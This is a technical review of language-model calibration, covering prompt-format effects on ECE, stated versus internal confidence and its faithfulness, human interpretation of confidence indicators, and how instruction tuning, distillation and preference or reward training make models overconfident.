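A calibration score from a single prompt describes the model and that prompt together. *Mind the Gap* gives a range of results for Llama 3.1 8B on the same MMLU questions:

| Prompt | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space and letter | ECE, bare letter | ECE, space and letter |
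|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.58% | 0.50% |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.1% | 64.2% | 1.92% | 1.07% |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.2% | 62.2% | 1.94% | 1.94% |
| Space before each listed option | 61.9% | 63.3% | 1.86% | 0.74% |
| Options before the question | 44.5% | 48.0% | 6.82% | 2.74% |
| Five random option orders, average | 61.5% | 63.4% | 2.98% | 0.56% |

Listing the options before the question lowered the model's accuracy by about 16 points, even with the better method of reading its answer letter. Its average confidence must have fallen by at least 12 points, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. So a prompt can change a model's confidence a lot while leaving it fairly well calibrated.

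A simple way to reduce position bias is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses four orders, so that every option appears once in every position. Suppose an unbiased model would give four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, but position bias doubles the weight of whichever option comes first. The option that should get 0.5 gets 0.67 when it is first, and 0.42, 0.42 and 0.45 in the other three orders. The average is 0.49, close to the unbiased 0.5.

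Averaging over option orders does not remove other format effects. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models on questions about images and found that changing the labels and punctuation around the options shifted accuracy and often reversed model rankings, even when the evaluation did not depend on option order. Researchers therefore need to vary labels and wording too.

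Averaging probabilities across prompts can also lower ECE by reducing the model's confidence, an effect that has little to do with artefacts. When the prompts favour different options, the highest averaged probability is lower than the average of the highest probabilities from the separate prompts. Otherwise, the two are equal. Lower confidence helps an overconfident model and hurts an underconfident one, so the Brier score and AUROC should accompany the ECE.

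Some researchers instead look for one good format. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) tries 32 combinations of instructions, answer formats and option symbols on a separate set of questions, and keeps the one whose predictions are most evenly spread over the options. This reduces bias towards one label, but balanced predictions can still be overconfident, and a score from the chosen format doesn't show how much scores from the other 31 would have differed. Choosing the format with the lowest ECE on the test questions would be worse, since some formats will score well by chance.

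Reporting the spread takes little extra room. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the space and letter read together, a report could give the ECE as 0.5% with the standard prompt and 0.5% to 2.7% across the six rows of the table. Running every combination takes more compute, since four option orders and five paraphrases mean 20 prompts for each question. A researcher with limited compute can run all 20 on a random sample of the questions and one format on the rest.

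## Stated confidence and its agreement with internal probabilities

Most people who use a chatbot see only its stated confidence, the numbers or phrases it writes about its own answers. The model samples these like the rest of its text, so they can vary between runs. For the same question, a model might write "90%" in six runs out of ten and "80%" in the other four.

Sampled confidence and P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true, are measured without using the model's stated confidence, and all three can differ. If 14 of 20 sampled answers name the same city, the sampled confidence is 0.70, but the same model might give that city a P(True) of 0.85 and write that it is "95% sure".

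### Faithful or calibrated

Faithful confidence matches the model's internal uncertainty, while calibrated confidence matches the facts, so a model can have either without the other. Each cell of this table describes an invented model that answers 100 questions with the same sampled confidence and the same stated number every time:

| | Calibrated | Not calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Both: sampled confidence 70%, states 70%, 70 correct | Honestly mistaken: sampled confidence 90%, states 90%, 60 correct |
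| Not faithful | Right by accident: sampled confidence 90%, states 60%, 60 correct | Neither: sampled confidence 60%, states 95%, 60 correct |

Testing whether a model's stated confidence is faithful to its internal probabilities requires no answer key, because both come from the model. Testing calibration does require one, but it can't show whether calibrated stated confidence also matches the internal probabilities. Recalibrating with a lookup table can produce confidence that is calibrated but unfaithful, because the table corrects the stated numbers without regard to the internal probabilities. Whether honesty requires faithfulness, calibration or both is a separate question.

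### How to measure P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True) for answers that the model itself had written:

1. They gave the model a question and sampled an answer at temperature 1.
2. They put the question and the answer into a new prompt, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False".
3. They read the probability the model gave to "(A)".

In a second version, they sampled five answers and listed all of them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas" before asking whether one was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third US president, and the list names Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then judges whether "James Monroe" is correct. The list gives the model some of the information in sampled confidence, because it shows that the model's answers disagree and that another name is more common.

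Showing the five samples clearly improved the Brier score on trivia, arithmetic and a test of predicting a passage's last word. It helped less on programming and school mathematics problems, where answers are long. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 solved examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so the examples seem mainly to have shown the model how to use the probability scale. Models also found their own answers harder to judge than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it considers right and wrong, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

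### Teaching and asking for numbers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic questions. The target confidence for each question was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If it got 30% of a type right, the training examples for that type used 30% as the target. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. Because every question of a type had the same target, the training mostly taught the model which types it found hard and did little to teach it to detect individual mistakes.

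Developers later found that tuned chat models could state their confidence as a number without such training. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues compared these stated numbers with token probabilities on TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. The stated numbers were usually better calibrated, often with about half the ECE.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reported less encouraging results, with most of the tested models' stated numbers being overconfident. Methods that used internal probabilities were somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, but both values are close to chance. The two studies are compatible, because a stated number can be better than a tuned model's distorted token probabilities and still be a poor guide to which answers are right.

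### Words as probabilities

People use a phrase such as "high confidence" for a range of probabilities and disagree about its meaning, but earlier studies gave each phrase one fixed probability, such as 90%. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) instead represents each phrase as a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which is highest at 0.5 and falls towards both ends.

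To compute the ECE, they divide each answer among the bins in proportion to this curve. With five equal-width bins, an answer marked "maybe" counts as 0.10 of an answer in the lowest bin and as 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 in the next four. The rest of the calculation is the same as for confidence stated as a number.

They asked models from 2024 to state either a number or one of 12 phrases, with these ECEs before any recalibration:

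| Model | SciQ, number | SciQ, phrase | TruthfulQA, number | TruthfulQA, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

For this comparison, Wang and colleagues reduced each phrase to the average of its distribution. The phrases had a lower ECE in every case but were not very informative. Their Brier scores on SciQ were 0.19, 0.22 and 0.22, about what each model would get by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

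GPT-4o also wrote the list of phrases and the distributions that define their meanings. These distributions worked better than ones fitted to a survey of people. The low ECEs therefore apply to a reader who understands "likely" as GPT-4o does, and a human reader may understand it differently.

When a model expresses its confidence only in phrases such as "likely", there is no number to correct, so Wang and colleagues recalibrate it by changing which phrases it uses. They estimate how much the calibration error would change if one phrase replaced another, then find a set of replacements that lowers the error without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. For example, they might change 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". They applied the same method to radiologists' X-ray reports. The radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "likely" and underconfident when they wrote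 "possibly".

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, go further and rewrite the whole answer. In the version that worked best, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 20 answers and group them by meaning. If 14 agree, the confidence is Beta(14, 6), with an average of 0.70.
2. Correct the average with Platt scaling. If answers at 0.70 are right only 55% of the time, the distribution becomes Beta(11, 9).
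3. Find the five phrases with the most similar distributions in a prepared list. Three language models had rated how confident various statements sounded with each phrase.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using these phrases as a guide.

With five open models, rewriting cut a version of ECE for confidence distributions by 50% on MMLU, 59% on the reading comprehension benchmark SQuAD 2.0, and 45% on TruthfulQA. Telling a model to hedge did worse. Language models provided the ratings in place of human readers, although Yeh and colleagues checked them against human ratings.

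They call the result more "faithful", meaning that the reader would be less surprised to learn whether the answer is right. In the example, the model's answers agree 70% of the time and the rewritten text conveys 55% confidence, so the text's confidence is better calibrated but less faithful in the sense used here.

### Testing faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tested faithfulness in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They compared the decisiveness of each claim in an answer, meaning how certain its wording sounds, with how consistently the model's other sampled answers supported it. The score for a claim is

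faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Averaging this score over all claims would overrate a model that is usually certain and always sounds certain, so Yona and colleagues average the scores within each level of internal confidence and then weight every level equally. On this measure, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. They found that the models did poorly and often sounded decisive when their sampled answers disagreed.

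The measure still rewards some unfaithful behaviour. A model that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75, because its wording would be 0.25 away from its internal confidence on average.

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, extended the test to models that write out long reasoning before answering. They compare decisiveness and internal confidence at each step of the reasoning, and estimate internal confidence in three ways:

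- Token probabilities: how strongly the model favours a few tokens at each point in the step.
- Internal features: token probabilities weighted by the model's internal features, with each step's confidence partly carried over from earlier steps.
- Resampling: the share of ten new continuations from the same point that agree with the original step.

The two reasoning models in the main results, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, had faithfulness scores between 0.65 and 0.79 on five question sets. Gani and colleagues call this moderate, but a model that used the same tone in every answer could score about as high, so the scores are weak evidence that the wording follows the model's confidence.

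Rank correlation is more informative, since a model that always used the same tone would get no credit. Gani and colleagues measured the correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence across whole reasoning texts. It was 0.63 when they estimated confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they estimated it by resampling. A model can therefore appear fairly faithful or hardly faithful, depending on how the researcher estimates its internal confidence.

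They also compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version trained further on long reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 had written:

| Model and test | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, mathematics | 0.974 | 0.943 | 0.914 |
| Reasoning, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.927 | 0.783 |
| Instruct, science and other graduate subjects | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.884 |
| Reasoning, science and other graduate subjects | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.642 |

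Internal confidence here is the estimate from internal features. The reasoning version wrote about ten times as much text and sounded less certain, with more hesitation and self-correction, but its internal confidence hardly changed. The original model's high scores are not strong evidence of faithfulness either, because its wording was nearly always confident and its internal confidence nearly always high.

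Prompts that asked the models to express their confidence faithfully improved accuracy but barely changed average faithfulness scores. Gani and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate decisiveness. On short texts, its ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, are asked to state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. Its developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, report the RMS calibration error of these stated confidences. In the first results, from early 2025, the error was above 70% for every model. A model that is right 8% of the time and always states the same confidence would have to state more than 78% to have an error that high.

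Calibration error can fall just because a model gets more answers right, so the early errors are weak evidence about newer models, which are much more accurate. Any comparison also needs accuracy and AUROC.

Gani and colleagues used the same questions but measured how decisive the tone of the reasoning steps was. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 6.3% of the questions right with an average decisiveness of 0.68, and QwQ-32B got 11.2% right with 0.55. The difference between decisiveness and accuracy is not a calibration error, because many individual steps can be correct even if the final answer is wrong.

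### How readers interpret confidence

People infer a model's confidence from more than its explicit statements about it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers when given the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better.

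Hedging also affects whether people accept an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions. First-person phrases like the one in the title made them less confident in a fictional AI search engine and less likely to agree with it.

Confidence stated as a number can still be ambiguous. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

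Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. Some saw a confidence indicator, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%), while others saw only source icons or no indicator.

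Confidence indicators had little effect on how accurate participants thought answers were. On average, they rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 out of 5 and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62. Participants also trusted percentages less than simple labels such as "high confidence", although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if it was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Overall, trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than among those who had seen a low one (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that it may be better for indicators to err on the side of caution. However, some of the larger fall may reflect the greater trust that high-confidence indicators had created at first.

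This experiment could not show whether people learn to use confidence over time, since each participant saw only one answer and the indicator was unrelated to whether that answer was correct. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Cabitza reports on 184 people who solved logic puzzles with help from an AI that gave confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved their decision accuracy by 20%, compared with only 2% for miscalibrated scores.

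## Instruction tuning and distillation

A calibrated base model can lose its calibration during instruction tuning, even though tuning minimises the same log loss as pretraining, because log loss rewards calibration only on text like the training text. Pretraining covers an enormous variety of text, while a tuning set might contain 50,000 responses in a similar style, and the model usually sees each one several times. The model can then lower its loss by becoming more confident about responses it has memorised, much as Guo and colleagues' image classifiers did with their training images.

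### Base models and their released versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using answer-label probabilities on MMLU. They tested each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt that the base model received and once with the chat template. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
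|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62.81% | 0.0664 | 0.1706 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 68.77% | 0.1176 | 0.1890 |
| Tuned, chat template | 69.12% | 0.1666 | 0.2005 |

Tuning tripled the average ECE of the six models, from 0.062 to 0.193, an increase of 0.131. The template added another 0.027. The paper prints these increases as percentages, but they are percentage points. The increase from tuning ranged from 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.322 for Gemma 3 4B, and the two smallest models account for two thirds of the total.

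The test set was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which would fit five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model could score an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so most of the base models may be better calibrated than they look. The template's effect is also small compared with this noise, though it was in the same direction in all six models.

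It is also unclear which answers the scores cover. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe them as covering all four options, but report an ECE of 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B with the template, at 58% accuracy. At that accuracy, even a model that always put all its probability on one option would have an ECE of only 0.21 over all four options, but 0.42 if only its top answer were scored.

Models released as "instruction-tuned" have usually also had preference training. Comparing them with their base models therefore measures the effect of everything developers did after pretraining, and can't show how much of the loss of calibration came from supervised fine-tuning.

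### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models are overconfident in answers that appear to be their own. To test this, they placed each option of a question in the model's turn of the conversation, then in the user's turn, and asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The average ECEs were:

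| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, answer in the model's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly assumes it would not have given an answer it wasn't confident in.

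That assumption is often reasonable in a real conversation, because a model usually gives the answer it considers most likely. It was misleading in this experiment, because the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, including ones it would not have chosen. The model's confidences in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, although only one option could be right. The prompts also differed in wording ("your answer" or "the answer"), so the position of the answer may not explain the whole effect.

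The proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This requires no retraining, and it closed about half the gap to the base models for P(True). But three quarters of the options in this test are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve the ECE. If a model judges only its preferred answer and is right 80% of the time, the same reduction could make it underconfident. The results are more reassuring on open questions, where the model judges one answer at a time. Putting the answer in the user's turn lowered the ECE of P(True) by 0.142 on school mathematics and 0.071 on TruthfulQA. With GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the improvement was 0.077.

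### Supervised tuning on its own

To isolate the supervised stage, researchers have to tune a base model themselves. Zhu and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two sets of examples, cut to the same size. Alpaca is a synthetic set that an OpenAI model expanded from 175 seed tasks written by people. OpenAssistant consists of conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues then ran the same three tests they had used on the Pythia models.

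Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more so with each pass through the data. Tuning on Alpaca worsened it the most. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, perhaps because it followed instructions better, but its calibration then worsened too. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so it can't explain the trend.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. They acknowledge that this explanation rests mostly on intuition, and the two sets differ in other ways, such as who wrote them.

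The damage was much smaller with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. With LoRA, the ECE often changed by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next. Zhu and colleagues also applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model and saw no further harm, but they used LoRA for this stage, which may be why.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned three models on three datasets, with and without label smoothing, which here spreads 0.1 of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The ECEs on MMLU, without and then with smoothing, were:

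| Tuning data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in every case and changed accuracy by at most about one point. Alpaca again gave the worst calibration for Mistral and Llama, which supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that the choice of tuning data matters.

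Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute the damage to distribution shift, meaning that the test questions differ from the tuning data. They use a 2024 theorem by Oh and colleagues that sets an upper limit on a model's error on shifted data. One term in this limit is the number of internal features divided by the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. For two features with variance 1 and correlation r, the smallest singular value is 1 − r, so the term is 2 if the features are uncorrelated and 20 if their correlation is 0.9. A model whose features largely duplicate each other therefore has a much weaker guarantee. Earlier research had found that further training makes features less diverse.

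This account is plausible but far from proved. A higher upper limit on error doesn't mean the error itself is higher, and the theorem assumes, among other things, that each pair of features follows a normal distribution. The success of smoothing doesn't confirm the account, because smoothing lowers confidence directly and would help an overconfident model whatever caused the overconfidence. Smoothing helped less in Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that small models with large vocabularies can't concentrate their probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

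A follow-up in other languages adds base models to the comparison. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned similar models on data in widely used languages and tested them on translations of MMLU into 42 languages. The average ECEs for models tuned on OpenHermes were:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned with smoothing |
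|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

In Yoruba, which is not in the tuning data, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate, so supervised tuning can cause overconfidence by itself. But the size of the effect varies greatly between models, and on a harder test with up to ten options, tuning lowered Mistral's ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13.

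Tuning doesn't change discrimination in a consistent direction. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models tuned for translation, reading questions or school mathematics, with 12 confidence measures based on token probabilities or on agreement between samples. It scores each measure with a form of accuracy-rejection curve and calls the result calibration, although the score depends only on how the measure ranks the answers. Of 216 combinations, 112 got worse after tuning and 104 got better; 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant. A measure that worked well on the base model therefore needs testing again after tuning.

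### Learning from another model's outputs

Alpaca is also an example of distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a usually larger teacher model. With hard targets, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's text or chosen answer. With soft targets, it learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every token or option.

*GLiDE* (2026) describes a small decision model that learns from both. If A is the correct option, the hard label says only that. The teacher's soft target might be 0.70 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.25 for C and 0 for D, which also indicates that C is plausible. With t for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the loss is

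loss = 0.3 × (−ln p(correct)) + 0.7 × Σ t(i) × ln(t(i) / p(i)), with the sum over all options i.

The second term, the KL divergence, is zero when the student matches the teacher. On this one question, the loss is lowest when the student gives A a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.79. But if the teacher is calibrated, A is right on 70% of the questions where the teacher gives it a probability of 0.70, and the loss over all of those questions is lowest when the student also gives A 0.70.

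A student distilled from an overconfident teacher learns much of that overconfidence. If the teacher gives 0.90 to answers that are right 60% of the time, and the loss puts weight 0.3 on the hard labels and 0.7 on the teacher's probabilities, the best probability for the student is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.81. The hard labels therefore remove only 30% of the teacher's overconfidence. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) warns that a teacher's probabilities can remain too extreme even after temperature scaling.

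*GLiDE* credits soft targets for its model's calibration. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) argues that they reduce overconfidence by spreading probability over several reasonable tokens. Hard targets can convey uncertainty too, if the teacher answers each question many times. For example, the student can learn that the teacher gives A in 70% of its answers to a question. But if the developers sample those answers at temperature 0.5, the share of A rises to 88%, and the student learns that share instead.

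A student model can become overconfident by learning from a teacher that is always right. Suppose the teacher correctly answers 100 questions with two options, the student can't distinguish the right option from the wrong one, and each option is right half the time. If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, its loss is lowest when it gives each option a probability of 0.5, which is calibrated. But if the teacher also writes "98% sure" every time, the student can learn to write the same while answering only 50 questions correctly.

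*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in on-policy distillation, where the student writes a response and is then trained to move its token probabilities towards the teacher's. In the experiments, the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a correct solution. Training also moves the confidence the student states at the end of its response towards the teacher's, which is close to 1 when the teacher has the solution.

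The loss can add to the student's overconfidence, because on-policy methods often reverse the KL divergence, swapping student and teacher in the formula. Suppose A is right on 70 of 100 questions that look the same to the student, and the teacher gives the right option a probability of 0.98 each time. The usual KL divergence is lowest when the student gives A 0.69, close to the true share, while the reversed one is lowest at 0.83.

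For Qwen3-8B on science questions, two on-policy methods, SDFT and SDPO, gave these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 points |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 points |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 points |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, distillation reduced overconfidence in all eight combinations of two models, two tasks and two methods, although they say it made overconfidence worse. Stated confidence rose in every case, but accuracy rose by more. The harm to discrimination is clearer. When Qwen3-8B learned to use software tools with SDFT, the share of pairs in which a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This measure gives no credit for ties, so a model that nearly always states 100% scores poorly. The other model, Olmo 3 7B,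 improved on the same measure.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the teacher's stated confidence with the student's own success rate over repeated attempts, and Qwen3-8B's overconfidence on the tool task fell from 32 points to slightly below zero without a loss of accuracy. This supports their explanation that the inflated confidence comes from the teacher's extra information.

Training a model on its own stated confidence can also reinforce its overconfidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on its own responses with different confidence targets. In the lowest tenth of the results, where the model was right 14% of the time, its stated confidence was 0.675 before this training, 0.756 after training on its own stated numbers, and 0.295 after training on estimates from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal features.

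Probes can also provide better soft targets. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained a probe on a teacher's features and the correct answers to algebra problems. The probe got 52% of the problems right, compared with 45% for the teacher's outputs, and students trained on the probe's probabilities were more accurate than those trained on the teacher's.

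Matching the teacher can be difficult. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) measures students' calibration against their teachers' probabilities rather than against the facts. Students of small teachers were overconfident by this standard. With larger teachers, the overall calibration error fell, but the students became underconfident where confidence was low.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a student model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, its small errors can add up until it faces situations the teacher rarely met. A confidence estimate fitted on the teacher will then be too high where the teacher could have recovered but the student can't. Researchers have hardly tested whether calibration carries over to smaller agents.

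## Preference training, reinforcement learning and long reasoning

Instruction tuning can make a model overconfident, but it still minimises log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. Preference training and correctness-reward training instead maximise expected reward, which is highest when the model always gives the highest-reward answer. This can cause distribution collapse, in which training concentrates the model's probability on one or a few answers, far beyond the chance that they are right.

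### How a 60% chance becomes 95% confidence

Suppose 100 questions with options A and B look the same to a model, and A is right on 60 of them. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model picks A with probability p, its average reward is

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p.

The reward keeps rising until p reaches 1, while log loss is lowest at p = 0.6:

| Probability of A | Average reward | Log loss |
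|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.23 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | infinite |

If answer A is right on 60 of 100 similar questions and answer B is right on the other 40, a model that picks A 60% of the time is right on 52 questions on average. If training raises that share to 95%, the average rises to 59, which helps a user who asks only once. But A is still right on only 60 questions, so a confidence of 0.95 in A is 35 points too high.

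Lowering the sampling temperature to about 0.14 would also raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.95, without changing the model's weights. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, suggest that future methods could keep the trained probabilities calibrated and sharpen them only when the model generates an answer.

A small lead also causes collapse, but more slowly. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, each update raises the log probability of each answer by its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The log-odds of A grow by 0.2 per update, so its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.95 in 13 updates. If A were right on only 51 of the 100 questions, going from 0.51 to 0.95 would take about 145 updates.

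Developers usually limit this drift with a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the new model and the starting one. The best new probability for each answer is then proportional to

starting probability × exp(average reward / β).

If the starting model gives A 0.60 probability, training raises that probability to 0.65 with β = 1, 0.80 with β = 0.2 and 0.95 with β = 0.08. A starting model that was calibrated on these questions therefore becomes overconfident at any β, though less so when the penalty is larger.

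### Why preference training adds overconfidence

In preference training, the reward usually comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the standard fit gives A a reward that is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. With β = 1, a starting model that gave A a probability of 0.50 would end at 0.60, which matches the share of people who prefer A. A model that started at 0.60 would end at 0.69, because training adds the preference to the one the model already had. With β = 0.1, that second model would end at 0.99 and would almost never choose B, which 40% of people prefer.

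Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and argue that it also affects questions with right and wrong answers, where it appears as overconfidence. Preference collapse doesn't require a separate reward model, since DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons, has the same optimum in this example.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism for stated confidence. They found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. Suppose a reward model gives a wrong answer 1.0 points when it comes with "60% sure" and 1.3 when it comes with "95% sure". The language model can then gain 0.3 points by changing the number. If right answers get the same bonus, training raises stated confidence for both,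 which hurts calibration and can also erase the difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers.

Training that rewards correct answers can collapse the model's probabilities without directly rewarding confident language. For example, a program that checks a mathematics answer ignores any confidence written beside it.

### Two early findings

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen the effect in 2022, when the answer-label probabilities of their RLHF model looked poorly calibrated. They attributed this to training that pushes the model towards the behaviour with the most reward. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration across all their evaluations.

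The formula with β helps explain why one temperature could do so much. Suppose a calibrated model has three groups of two-option questions, on which its preferred answer is right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and training pays for correct answers with β = 1/3:

| Before training | After training | After training, with temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

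Reward favours the better answer more strongly when the model is more likely to be right, so training multiplies all the log-odds by a similar factor, and dividing them by 2.5 nearly reverses the change. The information about which answers are doubtful remains after training. This example assumes that reward follows correctness, which is only roughly true of preference training. Much stronger training would push every probability so close to 1 that rounding and noise could hide the differences.

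OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a large commercial model's calibration before and after post-training. Its reliability diagrams cover a subset of MMLU and plot the probability of every answer option, not just the top one. The pretrained model's curve lies close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, and the ECE rises to 0.074 after post-training. Scoring only the top answer could give larger values. Like other comparisons of a released model with its base version, this one can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning.

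### Comparing training methods

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with a version that had supervised instruction tuning and another that had the same tuning followed by DPO. They measured sampled confidence when the models answered in full sentences. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which covers only models trained with log loss.

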